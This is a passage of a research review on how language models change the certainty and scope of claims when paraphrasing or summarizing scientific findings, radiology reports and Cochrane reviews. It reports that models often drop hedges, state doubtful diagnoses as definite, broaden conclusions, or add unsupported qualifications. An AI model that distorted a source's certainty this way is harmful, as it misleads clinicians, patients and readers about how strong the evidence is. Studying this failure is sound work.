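| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 |

Even the lowest rate is well above the roughly 13 percent that the judge reported for pairs meant to be equally certain, but most of the changes in the news rewrites were slight. The paraphrasing prompt also told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that follows this instruction can't keep "our results suggest" and has to express the same doubt another way, so an ordinary request to shorten or tidy a text might produce fewer changes.

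According to one source sentence, several studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. In its news version, gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence that", but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini and Qwen3 wrote nearly the same phrase with "Researchers" instead of "Scientists". "Provide evidence" is hardly a hedge, but "discovered" makes the finding sound more settled. Sometimes a model weakened the claim instead. Claude replaced a paper's claim of "remarkable efficacy" for a method of delivering cancer drugs with the statement that the system "shows promise".

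A tendency toward the middle could explain some of this, because sentences at either extreme of certainty can hardly become more extreme. To check, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano made 50 to 75 percent of the least certain findings more certain, and models made 20 to 50 percent of the most certain findings less certain. Claude and Gemini also made about a fifth of the most certain findings even more certain. Most of these models therefore seem to have a real tendency to increase certainty.

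Two models increased certainty roughly as often as they decreased it, but one of them, Llama 3.3, changed more paraphrases than any other model. Its balance may not be real either. According to the classifier that the team used to check the judge, Llama increased certainty almost twice as often as it decreased it. The classifier's overall rates were 25 to 36 percent for paraphrases and 29 to 42 percent for news rewrites. The problem appears under both measures, but its size depends on the measure, as does its direction for at least one model.

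Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, but several models also raised it in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

### Whole abstracts

People ask models to summarize abstracts more often than single sentences. Belem and colleagues therefore took 500 abstracts from five fields, choosing ones published in 2020 because people had almost certainly written them. The same five models rewrote each abstract at about its original length and summarized it in one sentence. The judge compared the certainty of the claims that appeared in both texts.

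It found changes in 15 to 25 percent of the claims, far fewer than for single sentences. But the changes leaned more heavily toward greater certainty, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases for every decrease. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 21 percent of claims more certain and about 2 percent less certain. Even gpt-5.4-nano, which was balanced on single sentences, produced about three increases for every decrease.

This result comes closest to ordinary use, but it relies on the untested version of the judge. The published rates also combine one-sentence summaries with full-length rewrites, although the summaries have much less room for qualifiers. The lower rate on abstracts is therefore hard to interpret. Context might help models preserve the original level of certainty, or the judge might miss small changes when comparing two whole texts.

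### Exaggeration by people

People exaggerated scientific findings long before language models, which learned to write from human text. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies in which press releases sensationalized the papers they announced. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) traces exaggerated health news to universities seeking attention for their research and news organizations seeking readers. Common forms of exaggeration include presenting correlations as causes and giving more direct advice than the paper did.

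To measure this, Wührl and colleagues took about 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, each paired with a sentence from a news story or a tweet about the same finding. People with degrees in the relevant field then rated them.

| Change from the paper | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
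| Stronger causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% |

The most common change in certainty was from "somewhat certain" to "certain". Larger shifts were about equally common in both directions, with 13 percent of uncertain findings becoming certain and 15 percent of certain findings becoming uncertain. Raters agreed little (kappa was about 0.2 for both certainty and generality), so individual labels are unreliable.

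Two news items about Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper also overstated its findings. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases, although the researchers had counted broader generalizations and had not tested whether the conclusions were accurate. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify. The comparison with experts used 600 summaries, none from Llama.

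Exaggeration can begin in the paper itself. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B read about 14,000 articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the journals, all except those in the humanities and the social sciences. A summary that matches the abstract's certainty could therefore still state the result more strongly than the discussion does. The study used one model to rate articles from one publisher, and Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that how a model interprets the text is what matters here.

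Belem and colleagues' judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9 percent of the human-written news sentences that matched their scientific findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent of the five models' news rewrites. They present this as a rough check on size because the conditions were so different. The journalists had whole papers and perhaps interviews to work from, and were writing stories with their own editorial aims, whereas each model had one sentence and an instruction to make it publishable.

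The choice of examples also favors the journalists. The team used only findings whose news version earlier raters had scored as a close match in content, which excluded most of the human sentences that had drifted furthest from the paper, but it did not filter out the models' worst rewrites. The human figure also depends on the measure, as the models' figures do. Wührl and colleagues drew on the same collection of findings, had people rate each sentence separately, and found that certainty changed in 60 percent of pairs, counting news and tweets together. A fair test would give journalists and models the same findings and instructions, and score both the same way.

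### Newer and larger models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally broadened findings more than older ones. The number of generalized summaries rose from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, from Claude 2 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, but fell with ChatGPT-4.5. Belem and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from about the same period, with mixed results. The table gives their rates for news rewriting, with decreases calculated from the other two columns.

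| Model | Any change | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

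Most small models on this task tended to inflate certainty. The larger Claude models made fewer changes, almost entirely because they raised certainty less often. Within the GPT family, the number of changes hardly differed between models, but the mix did, and the full GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened findings about as often as the smaller Gemini model but weakened them less often.

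The two studies are compatible because one is about model age and scope and the other about model size and certainty. Together they show that how well a model preserves scope is a poor guide to how well it preserves certainty. Claude models kept closest to the original scope in 2025, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the highest rate of changed certainty when rewriting findings as news. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, broadened conclusions more than any other model but increased and decreased certainty equally often according to the main judge.

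Both sets of results are also becoming dated. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newer models in March 2025. Belem and colleagues ran their experiments between March and May 2026, so their rates don't cover models released in the second half of that year. Rates differ so much between neighbouring models in one family that a later model's could be much higher or lower.

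## Diagnostic doubt and strength of evidence in medical summaries

In a patient's notes, a hedge helps the next clinician decide what to do. "Probable pneumonia" means the writer thinks pneumonia is more likely than not. "Possible pneumonia" means pneumonia is one reasonable explanation, and may call for another scan before anyone treats it. "Cannot exclude" often reflects the limits of the test more than the patient's condition. In an example from Du and colleagues, a radiologist notes that the contrast dye was badly timed and that no large blockage is visible, but adds that "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". The radiologist hasn't seen a clot in the lung and is warning that this scan could have missed one.

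### A benchmark of clinical notes

Du and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether models preserve these distinctions. It contains 1,200 documents, 200 from each of six types: three sections of hospital discharge summaries, two sections of radiology reports, and full pathology reports. A program searched them for about ninety cue phrases and paired each cue with its target, the condition or finding it modifies. The team used fixed rules for this step to avoid grading language models against another language model's labels. This produced 9,184 pairs at five levels.

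| Level | Examples of cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no", "negative for", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "monitor for", "?" | 706 |

The last level is for conditions that the writer mentions only as something to check.

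Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) then each rewrote every document twice, as a short handoff summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. All three models date from 2025, and none was its developer's strongest.

To score a rewrite, a program first looks for each target, either in the same words or in a phrase with the same code in a medical dictionary. The share it finds is the target retained rate. Four other metrics apply only to retained targets. In the embolism example, the cue is "cannot be excluded", the target is "pulmonary embolism" and the level is "possible". The metrics would treat different summaries as follows:

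- A summary that never mentions the embolism lowers the target retained rate and has no effect on the other metrics.
- "Possible pulmonary embolism" has a new cue at the same level, so it counts toward the uncertainty retained rate.
- "Pulmonary embolism", with no cue, counts toward the certainty assertion rate.
- "Likely pulmonary embolism" counts toward the partial certainty rate.
- "Unclear whether there is a pulmonary embolism" counts toward the over-hedging rate.

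Each model was run with two prompts. The baseline prompt described only the task. The guarded prompt also told the model to add nothing, to stay close to the original meaning and level of detail, and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". The table gives the main results as percentages. The last four columns are shares of retained targets.

| Model and task | Targets retained, baseline | Level kept, baseline | Scored as definite, baseline | Level kept, guarded | Scored as definite, guarded |
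|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, handoff | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 | 62.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini, handoff | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss, handoff | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 56.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude, patient | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| Gemini, patient | 46.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 46.1 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss, patient | 48.1 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 34.4 |

With the baseline prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for 34 to 46 percent of retained targets, and the program scored about 40 percent as definite assertions. Smaller shifts were rare, at 4 to 6 percent toward certainty and 1 to 2 percent away from it. The guarded prompt raised the share kept at the original level by 7 to 19 percentage points, with the larger gains in handoff summaries.

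The guarded prompt also made the models keep more targets. For Claude's handoff summaries, the share of all source targets that appeared at the right level rose from 24 to 42 percent. BERTScore, an ordinary similarity measure, rose by only about two points, from scores of 82 to 85 percent.

### Recognizing a level when asked

The researchers also tested whether a model could recognize the levels. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 snippets, 100 from each level, along with the target and definitions of the five levels. It chose the right level for 78.4 percent. It did best on "certain absent", with an F1 of 94.6, and worst on "possible", with 67.0. When it had to rank snippets by certainty, it got the whole order right for 86 percent of pairs but only 48 percent of groups of five.

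Du and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the low priority the model gives uncertainty when producing brief, fluent text, rather than difficulty recognizing it. The gap between 78 percent and 46 percent suggests this, but the two figures measure different things. The classification test asked about one target at a time, used equal numbers from each level, and scored the label the model stated. Scoring in the rewriting test depended on a program's ability to interpret the model's own wording.

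### Testing the two-in-five figure

About 35 percent of the pairs are "certain absent". A note with the words "no pneumonia" expresses no doubt about pneumonia, so a rewrite has no doubt to remove. The totals still include these pairs along with the hedged ones.

Statements of absence are also easy to miscount because the benchmark has only nine cues for them, mostly clinical shorthand. A model writing for a patient might naturally write "You do not have pneumonia", which contains none of these cues. Du and colleagues explain how their program finds a target in a rewrite but not how it assigns the new level. If it uses the same lists of cues, as seems likely, it would find "pneumonia" without a cue and score this correct sentence as a definite assertion of pneumonia.

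The effect on the headline figure could be large. Suppose 100 retained targets have the same mix as the source, with 35 absent and 65 at the other levels, and the program scores 40 as definite. If those 40 include all 35 absent targets, the models removed the cue from only 5 of the other 65, or 8 percent. If they include none, the models removed it from 40 of the 65, or 62 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the published rewriting results aren't broken down by level, so they can't narrow the range.

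Paraphrases can cause the same problem at other levels. "There is a chance that you have pneumonia" keeps the doubt but uses none of the listed phrases. Long notes are also difficult because a diagnosis can change during a hospital stay. Doctors might call pneumonia possible on Monday and confirm it on Wednesday. The benchmark keeps one pair per target and favours pairs that add a missing level to the document, so it could select Monday's "possible" and penalize a summary that correctly reports the confirmed diagnosis.

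The scoring could understate some errors. The scale runs from certain to uncertain, with "certain absent" at the certain end. A summary that changed "cannot be excluded" to "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" would therefore apparently count as a partial shift toward certainty, even though it might stop anyone from looking for the clot. The outcome rates are also incomplete, because the level-kept, definite, partial and over-hedged shares should cover every retained target but add up to only 84 to 93 percent, with no explanation for the rest.

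Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 of the source pairs and judged 82 percent correct, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.61). The paper reports no similar check on the scores for the rewrites. The "two in five" figure is therefore best read as the share of retained targets for which the program found no cue, and the share of doubtful diagnoses that became certain could be much lower or somewhat higher.

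The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the same counting errors affect both. But an instruction to stay close to the original encourages a model to copy its wording, which would raise the score even if the baseline version had expressed the same doubt in other words.

### Radiology sentences and whole reports

Belem and colleagues used their pairwise judge on radiology text, so their results don't depend on a list of cues. They took 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports and had five models paraphrase each sentence or simplify it for a patient. They also had the models rewrite 800 complete findings sections. The table shows the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed.

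| Model | Single sentences, paraphrased | Single sentences, simplified | Sentences in whole reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 25.8 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3 | 26.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1 | 18.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 26.0 | 4.5 |

In one case, the radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper limit of normal. The paraphrase, "The heart is a normal size", omitted both the hedge and the fact that the size was borderline.

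On single sentences, four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. The models made 25 to 30 percent of the least certain sentences more certain. This range is probably a better estimate of how often a model strengthens a doubtful radiology sentence than the two-in-five figure. However, it includes slight changes, and the models did not have to shorten the text.

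For four of the models, simplifying changed certainty less often than paraphrasing did, perhaps because the prompts differed. The simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, much like the guarded prompt of Du and colleagues, but the paraphrasing prompt did not.

Larger models from the same families weren't consistently better at preserving certainty when paraphrasing. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4 percent of sentences, close to Haiku's rate. GPT-5.4 changed 19.0 percent, more than the smaller gpt-5.4-mini at 11.1 percent.

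The absolute rates are uncertain here too. The judge marked a change in certainty in about 13 percent of the scientific pairs meant to be equally certain, so the lowest rate for single sentences, 12.5 percent, could be mostly noise. When the team scored the single sentences with a classifier instead, the five models' rates fell to between 3 and 13 percent. Nearly all the changes the classifier found were increases in certainty, even for Llama.

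The rates for whole reports are much lower partly because of how the team chose the text. Half of the 800 single sentences came from a set that a classifier had labelled uncertain, whereas the rate for whole reports is an average over every sentence in the findings sections. Those sections have about six sentences on average, most of them plain descriptions such as "The right lung is clear".

This difference can't explain the whole gap. Suppose a model changes 25 percent of the single sentences, and every change is in the uncertain half, so that it changes 50 percent of uncertain sentences. If one sentence in six in a report is uncertain, the model would still change about 8 percent of the sentences in reports, well above the measured 2 to 5 percent.

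As with the research abstracts, the rest of the gap could come from helpful context or from the less tested version of the judge, which doesn't score doubtful sentences that a rewrite leaves out.

Even a low rate of changed sentences can affect many patients. If a model changes 3 percent of sentences, independently of one another, about 17 percent of six-sentence reports will contain at least one change.

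### How GRADE expresses certainty of evidence

Clinicians also rely on summaries of research about treatments, where the doubt concerns a body of studies instead of one patient. A systematic review gathers and assesses the studies on a question. Many reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence that a drug relieves pain might be strong while the evidence about its side effects is weak.

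GRADE considers five possible problems:

- risk of bias, from flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- imprecision, often because the studies had too few participants
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, when the people or treatments studied differ from those in the question
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results remain unpublished.

The system has four levels and recommends standard wording for each. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, lists the wording. Applied to the invented Drug X, it would be:

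| Certainty of evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | Drug X reduces relapse. |
| Moderate | Drug X probably reduces relapse. |
| Low | Drug X may reduce relapse. |
| Very low | The effect of Drug X on relapse is very uncertain. |

In a review that uses set wording for each of four levels of certainty, "may" marks a low-certainty claim. A summary that drops "may" presents the claim as high certainty, and one that changes it to "probably" presents it as moderate. A synonym can also cause problems, because "Drug X appears to reduce relapse" doesn't correspond to any of the four levels. The safest summary would keep the review's verb and state the certainty grade.

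Some medical reviews don't include a certainty rating for a summary to preserve. *Effectiveness of Physical Exercise Programs in Reducing Secondary Lymphedema* examined reviews of exercise for swelling after breast cancer and found that only one reported certainty using GRADE, so its researchers had to rate the evidence themselves.

### Plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews

Cochrane publishes each of its systematic reviews with a summary for people without medical training. According to Cochrane Canada's *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, tens of thousands of people now reach these summaries through AI-assisted platforms, and many never open the original.

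Research on model-written medical summaries often doesn't measure whether they preserve the source's certainty. *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* (Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan, 2025) studied readability and style. *Towards Trustworthy Summarization of Cardiovascular Articles* (Partalidou, Passali and colleagues, 2025) measured the model's own uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it gave to each word.

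Early summaries had more basic problems. *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, a 2023 preprint, rated three model-written summaries of evidence reviews accurate, four slightly wrong about the results, and three seriously wrong because they misreported the number of participants.

Later results are more favourable. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o summarize the abstracts of 18 recent reviews and compared its summaries with the published human ones. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group scored all 36 summaries against a ten-point checklist without knowing who had written them. In 64 percent of ratings, they judged that ChatGPT sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence, compared with 36 percent for the human authors.

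Both the ChatGPT and the human summaries did worst on this point out of the ten. The ChatGPT summaries met most of the others at least 89 percent of the time. Editors and laypeople together considered 64 percent of the ChatGPT summaries good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36 percent of the human ones.

The study is a limited test of whether summaries preserve certainty. The two editors were also co-authors, although the blinding reduces the risk of bias. The team used a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance, which they had refined after earlier versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content. A summary could also satisfy the checklist by saying in general terms that the evidence was weak, while still writing "reduces" where the review had "may reduce".

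In a larger trial, reported in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three summaries drafted with ChatGPT or the published human summaries of the same three reviews. Readers of the ChatGPT versions answered 88.9 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 89.0 percent for readers of the human versions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 percentage points, well within the 10-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Both sets of summaries met all the trial's standards for quality and safety, and readers trusted them about equally.

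This result is good evidence for using a model with human supervision. According to the trial's protocol (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2025, published under the same title), the prompt required a clear statement of the certainty of the evidence, and two experts were to review each draft, with up to three rounds of revision. The reviewers found and corrected numerical errors before participants saw the summaries, so the result doesn't show how well readers would understand an unchecked draft.

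The trial also provides less evidence about readers' understanding of certainty than about their comprehension in general. ISRCTN's *Which works better*, the trial's public registry entry, describes two questions on the quality of the evidence, one about its limitations and one about its strength. The main result averages ten questions, so if readers of the ChatGPT summaries had scored ten points lower on those two, the average would have fallen by only two points.

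A more direct test would compare the wording of each result with its grade in the review. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026) used models to classify whole summaries as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear. They concluded that a general model such as GPT-4o may be more reliable at this than the smaller models they had trained for the task. Their check is coarser, because a single label for a summary can't show that "may" became "probably" for one outcome.

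In the *Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews*, Flemyng and colleagues (2025) advise authors to disclose when AI has made or suggested GRADE ratings, or drafted plain-language summaries or text about the strength of the evidence.

### Judging the strength of evidence without a grade

Some systems have to draw conclusions from studies without a finished review to copy. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tests this by giving models summaries of the studies and asking them to choose "Higher", "Lower", "No Difference", "Insufficient Data" or "Uncertain Effect". The last three are easy to confuse. "No Difference" is a finding that two treatments work about equally well, while "Uncertain Effect" means that the studies can't settle the question. A summary that reported "No Difference" when the effect was uncertain would sound cautious but would claim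 more than the evidence supports.

If a summary leaves out the evidence grade, a reader might ask another model how strong the evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether 22 open models could judge that strength from a claim alone, using 20,611 medical claims with grades converted to a common four-level scale. When asked for the grade, the models did no better than chance.

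The language models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while reading, contained somewhat more information. A simple statistical model trained on these activations scored a median of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But much of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and it didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems.

The test was harder than judging evidence from a full paper, which models did fairly well in the study of microbes and cancer described earlier. The labels were also rough, because about 96 percent of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades were bands of a risk-of-bias score, not the judgments of a GRADE panel. Even an expert might struggle to guess such a band from one sentence. The result suggests that models can't reliably restore a grade that an earlier summary has left out, but it doesn't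 show that they would ignore a grade in the source.

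## Why models drop hedges, and which remedies work

The clinical tests by Du and colleagues suggested that models drop hedges for some reason other than a failure to recognize them. Researchers have tested two possible causes, shortening and the model's own assessment of a claim, and have partly tested a third, the influence of journalistic style. A fourth, training on human preferences, is still mostly conjecture.

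### Brevity

A sentence stays grammatical without its hedge, so a model that needs to save words might cut the hedge first. Belem and colleagues examined this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their regression used relative change in length, similarity in meaning, task and model to predict whether a rewritten scientific finding sounded more certain than its source. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty (a coefficient of −0.96). With length held constant, news rewrites were still more likely than paraphrases to do so (0.74; p < 0.001 for both coefficients). As noted earlier, certainty also often rose in news rewrites of almost the same length as their sources.

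Shortening therefore can't be the only reason models drop hedges. The regression is weaker evidence that shortening is a cause at all, because deleting "may" makes a sentence both shorter and more certain, regardless of why the model deleted it.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress short notes for an agent's memory under different length limits. The first limits ranged from a sentence or two for a single note to eight words a line for six notes. Under all of them, the strongest model kept every claim's standing, meaning its source and level of doubt. Kwon then cut the limit to 25 or 12 words for eight notes. In the main experiment, at these limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a claim's standing in 44 to 86 percent of trials, depending on the model and the note's format. The comparison is rough because the claims and models changed along with the limits,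 but it fits the idea that tight space causes losses.

The remedy is to allow longer summaries. Adding "may" takes only one word, which most summaries have room for. But a twelve-word summary of eight notes has almost no space for sources, whichever model writes it.

### Journalistic habits

Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn a genre's conventions for expressing certainty from their training text and apply them regardless of how certain the source was. Science journalism, for example, often states findings confidently, while radiologists have established ways of grading doubt. In the researchers' tests, models changed the certainty of findings more often when asked for a *New York Times* sentence instead of a paraphrase, and the increase ranged from 5 to 27 percentage points across models. The two models with the largest increases, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tended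 to adopt journalistic phrasing, while gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the papers' own "We find".

The requested style affects how certain the models sound, but this doesn't show where the habit of dropping hedges came from. Testing that would require training similar models with and without science news, which Belem and colleagues did not do. Genre also can't explain why the models changed certainty in plain paraphrases.

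Hedges may also be becoming less common in researchers' own writing. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8 percent. This is consistent with models removing hedges from papers they helped to write, but authors might also have become bolder for other reasons.

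Peters and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralize because they associate generic wording with broader and stronger evidence. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek made this association in the team's survey, but the team did not test whether it affects the summaries those models write.

A writer who needs to preserve the source's level of certainty can avoid asking for a journalistic voice. This should help most with the models that change their phrasing most, but the paraphrase results show that it won't be enough.

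### Training on human preferences

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on pairs of answers. A person or another model picks the better answer in each pair, and training makes answers like that one more likely. If the raters prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) provided early evidence for this. It compared how models answered questions at different stages of training, and they began to favor phrases that strengthen certainty after training on human feedback. The preference data also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Those models are now old, and answering a question is different from rewriting someone else's claim. *The Polite Liar* (2025) uses the same mechanism to explain why models sound confident in general, but its argument is conceptual and it reports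 no experiment of its own.

Peters and Chin-Yee use this to explain the broader conclusions they found in newer models. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT-4.5 is only one model and may have differed from the others in many ways. It also added about as many generalized conclusions as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a finished release.

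Automated raters can also penalize hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every model tested as a job interviewer scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.61 and 3.28. Developers who trained on such scores could teach a model to drop its hedges.

Other raters reward hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that describes images, before and after training on a model judge's preferences. Across three benchmarks, training made "appears to be" and its variants about twice as common, and "seems to be" four times as common. The model was describing pictures, so it had no source text whose certainty it had to preserve.

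Recent GPT models can also add doubt that their sources don't contain. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked twelve models to revise them to hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph and recorded which of its claims the revision had softened or retracted. The table shows some of the results.

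| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared the full papers with the revisions GPT-6 Astra made when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 that the students checked, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

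When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifying words from the revisions, the overall score from two model reviewers fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. Four human readers, however, found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read than the ones it had only polished. Training models on scores like the reviewers' could increase unsupported doubt, although Liao and colleagues can't tell which part of training produced the behaviour they observed.

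Preference training can therefore raise or lower expressed certainty, depending on what the raters reward. Belem and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this training caused the inflation of certainty in ordinary rewriting. To find out, researchers could have one model rewrite the same source sentences before and after preference training, then compare the results.

### The model's opinion of the claim

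A model might strengthen claims it would rate as likely and weaken those it would rate as unlikely. For example, it might change "Drug X may reduce" to "Drug X reduces" because most of the similar drugs in its training text worked.

Belem and colleagues tested this on their scientific findings. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each claim and how certain it was, and combined the answers into one score. They then compared the scores with how much the model's rewrites raised or lowered the certainty of the claims. If opinions drove the changes, higher scores should go with larger increases in certainty. The rank correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

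This is evidence against a simple version of the idea, at least for scientific findings, although a model's stated opinion may not capture everything it learned about a subject. Belem and colleagues also suggest that models use familiar phrasings when a claim resembles text they have seen often. That could help explain why the models changed certainty less in radiology sentences, which describe individual patients. But the two kinds of text differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of familiarity separately.

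### Temperature

A model can also drop a hedge by chance, because the system usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the chance of picking a word with original probability p is proportional to p^(1/T).

Suppose that after "Drug X" a model gives "reduces" a probability of 0.6 and "may" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, "may" appears 40 percent of the time. At 0.7, it appears 36 percent of the time. At 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable word, so "may" never appears. If the two probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would always keep the hedge. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick its most probable word more often, whether that word keeps the hedge or drops it.

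The two main studies reached opposite conclusions about temperature.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarizing research abstracts | Paraphrasing single findings or rewriting them as news |
| Comparison | Temperature 0 with 0.7 | Temperature 0 with 1, leaving out the least likely words |
| What they measured | Generics, present tense and recommendations | Any change in certainty, according to a model judge |
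| Result at temperature 0 | Odds of a generalized conclusion 76% lower | Changes in certainty 9 to 20% more common, mostly increases |

The 76 percent is a reduction in odds. If half of the summaries generated at a temperature of 0.7 had a generalized conclusion, about 19 percent would have one at a temperature of 0. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries.

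Both results could be right, because scope and certainty are different properties. A model at temperature 0 might keep a finding in the past tense and limited to 212 adults, but still change "suggested" to "showed". The studies also used largely different models, and a model has more wording to copy from a whole abstract than from a single sentence.

The evidence supports trying a low temperature to preserve scope, but not to preserve certainty. Random word choice doesn't explain the changes in certainty, since they became more common without it. A study that scored the same summaries for scope and certainty at several temperatures would give clearer evidence. Many users can't change the temperature because most chat interfaces hide the setting, and Kwon found that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects it even when a program sends it directly.

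### Instructions in the prompt

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of their summaries had one under each prompt.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
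|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
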